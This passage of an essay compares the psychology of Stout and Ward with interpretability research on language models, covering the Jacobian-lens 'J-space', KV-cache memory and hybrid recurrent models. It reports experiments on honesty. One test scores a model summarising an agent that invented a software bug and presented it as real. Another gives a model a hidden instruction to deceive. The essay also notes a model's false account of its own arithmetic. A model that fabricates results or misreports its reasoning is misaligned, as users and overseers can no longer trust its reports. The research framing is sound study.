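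Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test in which a person or model has to avoid an obvious response. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, for instance by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. It then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. So a state that disposes the model to say a word can also help it avoid saying that word.

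### Available for many uses

The main limit of these experiments is that the researchers started with states the model could report and then found that those states had many other uses. This is good evidence that reportable states are widely available in these models, but weaker evidence that all widely available states are reportable, because the lens can't find a concept that has no single token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name might not appear at all. In some layers, the model also amplified certain sparse autoencoder features more strongly than it amplified the lens directions. The researchers take this to mean that the lens only approximates the states the model uses in this way.

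A state may be unreportable only because the model isn't currently using it for a task that requires a report. For example, the state that a model uses to break lines carries information about line length, and an error in it should put the break in the wrong place, so it is a good candidate for a representation. When answering a question requires the length as a number, the model produces another state with the same information in a form it can report. The information is therefore available for report even when the first state isn't. A speaker's rules of grammar are different, since no question will bring them to mind.

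Stich would presumably count the state behind the line breaks as subdoxastic. The states in the J-space are more like beliefs, because the model can use one of them to answer several kinds of question. But wide use is only part of what makes something a belief. The lens gives only a list of words. On Dienes and Perner's account, this list, like a list of features for Clouseau's hotel and train, shows properties without showing what the model attributes them to. The model may also have states that connect the properties to what they describe, but the lens would miss them.

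## Where does the comparison between implicit ideas and network states fail?

Ward and Stout described states that alter a perception without occurring as separate ideas, and language models similarly have states that alter the output without appearing in it. The researchers who studied these model states weren't testing Ward's or Stout's theories, so the comparison is an interpretation of their results, except where they draw a parallel with human memory themselves.

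### Do the earlier items persist?

By the time we hear the last note of a tune, the earlier notes have gone. "These do not persist, but only their effects," Stout wrote of the items in such a series. This describes a simple recurrent network well. Such a network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a state of fixed size, which depends only on the previous state and the new item:

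*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

A transformer's attention layers work differently, because they store a key and a value for every token in the KV cache. At each later step, an attention layer compares a query from the current token with all the stored keys, then averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query more closely.

Suppose Stout's items *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the numbers 4, 2, 6 and 1. The recurrent network halves its old state and adds the new item, while the attention layer stores each number as a value.

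| Item | Recurrent state | Values in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *b* = 2 | 4 | 4, 2 |
| *c* = 6 | 8 | 4, 2, 6 |
| *d* = 1 | 5 | 4, 2, 6, 1 |

When *d* arrives, half of the old state of 8 remains, so Stout's *m*₃ is 4. If the items had been 0, 4, 6 and 1, the recurrent state would have gone from 0 to 4 to 8 to 5. It ends at 5 either way, so the network's later behavior cannot depend on whether the sequence began with 4 or 0.

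The cache preserves the difference. Suppose the query at *d* scores 5 against the key for *a* and 0 against the other keys. Softmax then gives *a* a weight of 0.98 and each of the others 0.0066. For the first sequence, the layer's output is

0.98 × 4 + 0.0066 × (2 + 6 + 1) ≈ 3.98

For the second it is about 0.07. Another query could retrieve *b* or *c* just as accurately. The items persist in a transformer, so Stout's claim is false for transformers.

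The important difference is whether a network's state keeps its inputs separate, not whether the network is recurrent. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) shows that a transformer can be described as a recurrent network whose state gains a row with each token. A recurrent network with a large enough state could also keep four numbers in four separate places. But the recurrent layers in today's language models usually combine their inputs. In the version that *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) describes, each token adds the product of its key and value to a running sum. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) notes that such a state has no separately addressable value for each earlier position.

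A network must also learn to use what it stores. Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, gave models a list of ten nouns, some other text and then a second list. They measured surprisal, which is high when a model gives a word a low probability. GPT-2's surprisal on the second list, as a share of its surprisal on the first, was 2 percent for an exact repeat, 58 percent for the same nouns in a new order and 96 percent for new nouns. A transformer with random weights showed no such drop, although it had access to every earlier token. An older type of recurrent network kept only a rough gist of the list, as it was insensitive to the order of the nouns and did better when they were related in meaning.

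### After-effects inside the cache

A transformer also keeps after-effects, because above the first layer it computes each key and value from a state that already contains information from earlier tokens. The cached entry for *c* is therefore more like Stout's *cm*₂ than like *c* alone.

DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested whether these after-effects are enough to recover a lost item. They gave five models a secret code followed by filler text, and kept only the latest 512 entries in the cache. Once the code's own entry was no longer in the cache, the models had to pick the code from four candidates. Their accuracy ranged from 32 percent for the smallest to 100 percent for Meta's Muse Glimmer. When the models recomputed everything from the last 512 tokens, their average accuracy was 24.4 percent, no better than guessing, as soon as the code fell outside that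 text. The surviving entries had evidently carried information about the code, much as the end of "fructify" still lets us know which word we have said.

*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence. One of its texts says that Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, created the character Abe Sapien, then later names a different creator. A model needs the earlier statement to answer a question about who employed the original creator. When the researchers hid such statements but left the later cache entries unchanged, three models answered 74 to 82 percent of these questions correctly. When they also recomputed the later entries without the hidden statements, accuracy fell to between 33 and 60 percent. Moving the existing entries to new positions without recomputing them made almost no difference.

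Some networks have both kinds of memory. According to *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026), language models increasingly combine recurrent layers with occasional full attention. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had two such models read an instruction like "Answer only in French", then continue with only the cache or only the recurrent state. With only the cache, the models could name the requested language but hardly ever answered in it. With only the recurrent state, they followed the instruction 70 to 80 percent as often as usual. When the models had to look up an item from a list or a small dictionary, the cache alone preserved 64 to 98 percent of their normal accuracy, and the recurrent state alone preserved none.

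Removing half of a model's memory might disrupt it in other ways, so the researchers also combined the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99 percent of cases, the answer gave the fact from the first text in the language of the second. Afendulev and colleagues compare this division to the one psychologists draw between explicit and implicit memory. It also resembles the case of Ach's hypnotised subject, who followed an instruction he could not give as his reason. Both models were small and the tasks were artificial, so the division may be less clear in larger models or more natural tasks. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the recurrent layers in hybrid models construct the query that attention uses, so the after-effect helps select which item is retrieved.

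### Might Stout have been wrong about people?

The brain may store items in a similar way. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) propose that it keeps keys in the medial temporal lobe and values in the neocortex, and that we forget mainly because we fail to retrieve what we have stored. If so, the earlier notes of a tune may remain in a listener's brain even when the listener experiences only their effect.

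*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* emphasises that human working memory fades within seconds, whereas a language model's attention can retrieve any earlier state computed in a lower layer. It adds that people may briefly hold items in changes to their synapses, a mechanism mathematically related to attention. Stout's claim is therefore safer as a description of what we experience than of what the brain retains.

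Gershman and colleagues also describe a theorem that bears on Ward's dispute with Bain over whether a present perception adds up past ones. A version of Bain's sum is exactly right for one simple kind of network layer, a linear layer trained by gradient descent. The layer's output for a new input equals the output its starting weights would give, plus one term for each training input. Each term is the correction made for that training input, multiplied by that input's similarity to the new input.

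For example, suppose a layer has a single weight, which starts at 0. Training on the input 1 with a correction of 0.5 adds 1 × 0.5, and training on the input 2 with a correction of −0.1 adds 2 × (−0.1). The weight is now 0.3, so a new input of 2 gives 0.6. The sum over past inputs gives the same answer:

(2 × 1) × 0.5 + (2 × 2) × (−0.1) = 0.6

Ward's complaint that nobody can recover the separate impressions still holds, since a single correction of 0.3 for the input 1 would have left the same weight. But his objection that a sum of a child's handwriting would contain too many bad strokes does not apply, because this sum contains corrections rather than copies.

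### Who does the analysing?

Stout analysed experience by introspection. He noticed that "clap" resembles the noise it names partly because our lips clap together when we say it. He concluded that a trace of movement is part of how a clap sounds to us, even though we don't notice it until we reflect. Yet he thought that examining the meaning of "wealth" creates images that were not there before. He had little basis for treating the two cases differently except how each seemed to him, and he knew that people can misjudge their own states, as when a man feels angry but thinks he does not.

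Recording a network's activations avoids some of this trouble, because copying the numbers doesn't change them and researchers can run the same input again to examine the same state. But researchers who use probes have to choose which concepts to look for. The Jacobian lens doesn't require this choice, but its top words sometimes make no sense even to the researchers who developed it. Other methods describe an activation in free text, which can express more but may include details that the activation doesn't support.

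Someone reading Gray's *Elegy* can reject an outsider's description of what she has in mind, which might correct a mistake. Othello-GPT could not report that it tracked "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and Claude's false account of how it adds shows that being able to answer doesn't guarantee an accurate report. But researchers could test a new description of Othello-GPT's states by editing them, whereas Stout could not edit a reader's idea of a poem.

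### Can an activation become free?

Ward thought that a tied idea could become free of the perception it belonged to. A comparable activation would at first occur only while the network processed a certain input, but would later occur without that input and be useful in other tasks.

While Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting, a state for "orange" appeared. The state looks free because the sentence had nothing to do with fruit, but the instruction to think about citrus fruits was still in the cache, where the model could read it again at every word. Researchers could hide the instruction's cache entries after the copying had begun and see whether the state survived and still affected what followed. If it did, that would show that the state was free, but not that it had once been tied. To show that it developed from tied to free, they would have to follow the same state through training.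 Anthropic's researchers don't yet know when the J-space emerges in training or whether it emerges gradually.

An experiment called counterfactual reflection training comes closer. Researchers let Claude Haiku 4.5 work partway through thousands of tasks, stopped it, and added a question, such as whether there were principles it should be considering. They then trained it only on answers to these questions, which a model had written using principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

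In the tests that followed, the model was not asked to reflect. In one test, it had to summarise the progress of an agent that had invented a software bug after failing to find a real one. A score of 0 meant openly admitting the invention, and 1 meant presenting the bug as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also appeared more often in the lens before the model answered. Removing 176 directions for such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25.

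The original model's answers therefore didn't seem to depend on those directions. This suggests that training gave the model new working states rather than just making old ones reportable, and the researchers call the new contents "implanted". The evidence is more mixed in a second test, which gave the model a role with a hidden instruction to deceive. Removing 63 such directions raised even the original model's deception score, from 0.38 to 0.48. Some of those states must already have been reducing its deception, and training may have strengthened them.

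Neither result rules out an earlier state with the same content that the lens couldn't read. Researchers could look for one by training a probe on the original model, then checking whether the state it finds still exists after training and feeds the reportable one. If it does, the model would have two states with related content, as it does for line length, where it uses one state to break lines and another to report how long they are. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the J-space as re-encoding such content in a verbal format. Becoming reportable would then be more like finding images for "wealth" than uncovering an idea that was already complete. This may be compatible with Ward's view, since he compared the growth of perception to a caterpillar's change into a butterfly.

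### Appetite and training

Stout's chick learns about the caterpillar because the chick is hungry. Stout thought that the lasting traces that give things their meaning form mainly while an animal or person is attending to something with continuous interest. When a chick misses what it pecks at, it tries again with slight variations, and when anything obstructs it, it becomes dissatisfied and changes its behaviour.

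A language model's training objective also leads to changes after errors, but it changes the model's weights, which stay fixed when people use the model. The network needn't contain any state concerned with the objective, so the objective is more like the natural selection that gave chicks their appetite than like the appetite itself. In theories that base content on function, either natural selection or a training objective can be a source of functions, but Stout's account of learned meaning relies on appetite or interest.

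Training as an assistant produces something a little closer to interest. The researchers tested a model before and after this training with a message from someone whose pain had gone after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. As the model read that the pain was gone, the lens showed words such as "pain" and "feels" before training, and "unsafe" and "dangerous" after it. Those warning words did not appear when the dose was 1,000 mg. After training, what the message brought up depended on what an assistant should do about it, much as the caterpillar's meaning for the chick depended on what had happened when the chick seized one.

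A model that rewrites a program after a failed test also persists with varied effort. But another experiment suggests that conflict in a model needn't work like the dissatisfaction Stout describes. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then began its answer with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88 percent of cases the model went on to argue for that option. When they began the answer with a factual error or an obviously wrong claim about someone else's preference, the model corrected itself or stopped in nearly every case. So the model could change course after a bad beginning, but the state behind "BUT" was not enough to make it do so.

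### What a pun feels like

Stout's *m* is a change in consciousness. To illustrate such a change, he retells a joke about an Oxford scholar who meets a porter carrying a hare and asks whether it is his own hair or a wig. Stout thought the puzzled porter's experience would switch between two quite different states, as when someone steps from a lighted room into a dark one.

When researchers mixed the inputs for two countries, a model's activations also switched abruptly from one to the other. This does not show that the model experienced anything, and the paper on the J-space takes no position on subjective experience. The model's own report would not settle the question either if, as Stout held, having an experience differs from knowing about it.

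If a state must be a change in consciousness to count as Stout's *m*, measuring activations cannot establish that a network has one. But Stout partly separated the experience from its causes. He had no doubt that traces of past experience affect what we feel when we understand the word "yellow", and he said that whether or not they do, they help determine what we take the word to mean. That causal role can carry over to networks, but Stout was describing a person's awareness of meaning. For a network, we would have to describe instead how earlier inputs affect what it later does with a word.

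### Neither too little nor too much

Ward warned against describing a tied idea either too weakly or too strongly, and the same warning applies to the recurrent state in a hybrid model. Afendulev and colleagues gave their models a list including "bed", "pillow", "dream" and "snore", then asked whether "sleep" had been in it. The models correctly said no when they had only the cache, but said yes much more often when they had only the recurrent state. With only the recurrent state, they rarely said yes to an unrelated word. They also accepted "sunlight" after a list that included "sunflower" and "moonlight", but seldom when only one of its two parts had appeared.

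This state distinguishes words that fit the list from words that don't, and it can also keep the model answering in French, so it is more than a residue. But the model can't use it to tell which of the fitting words were on the list, so it doesn't contain the list itself. The state is more like the familiarity that Ward wrote as γ than like a memory of each word.
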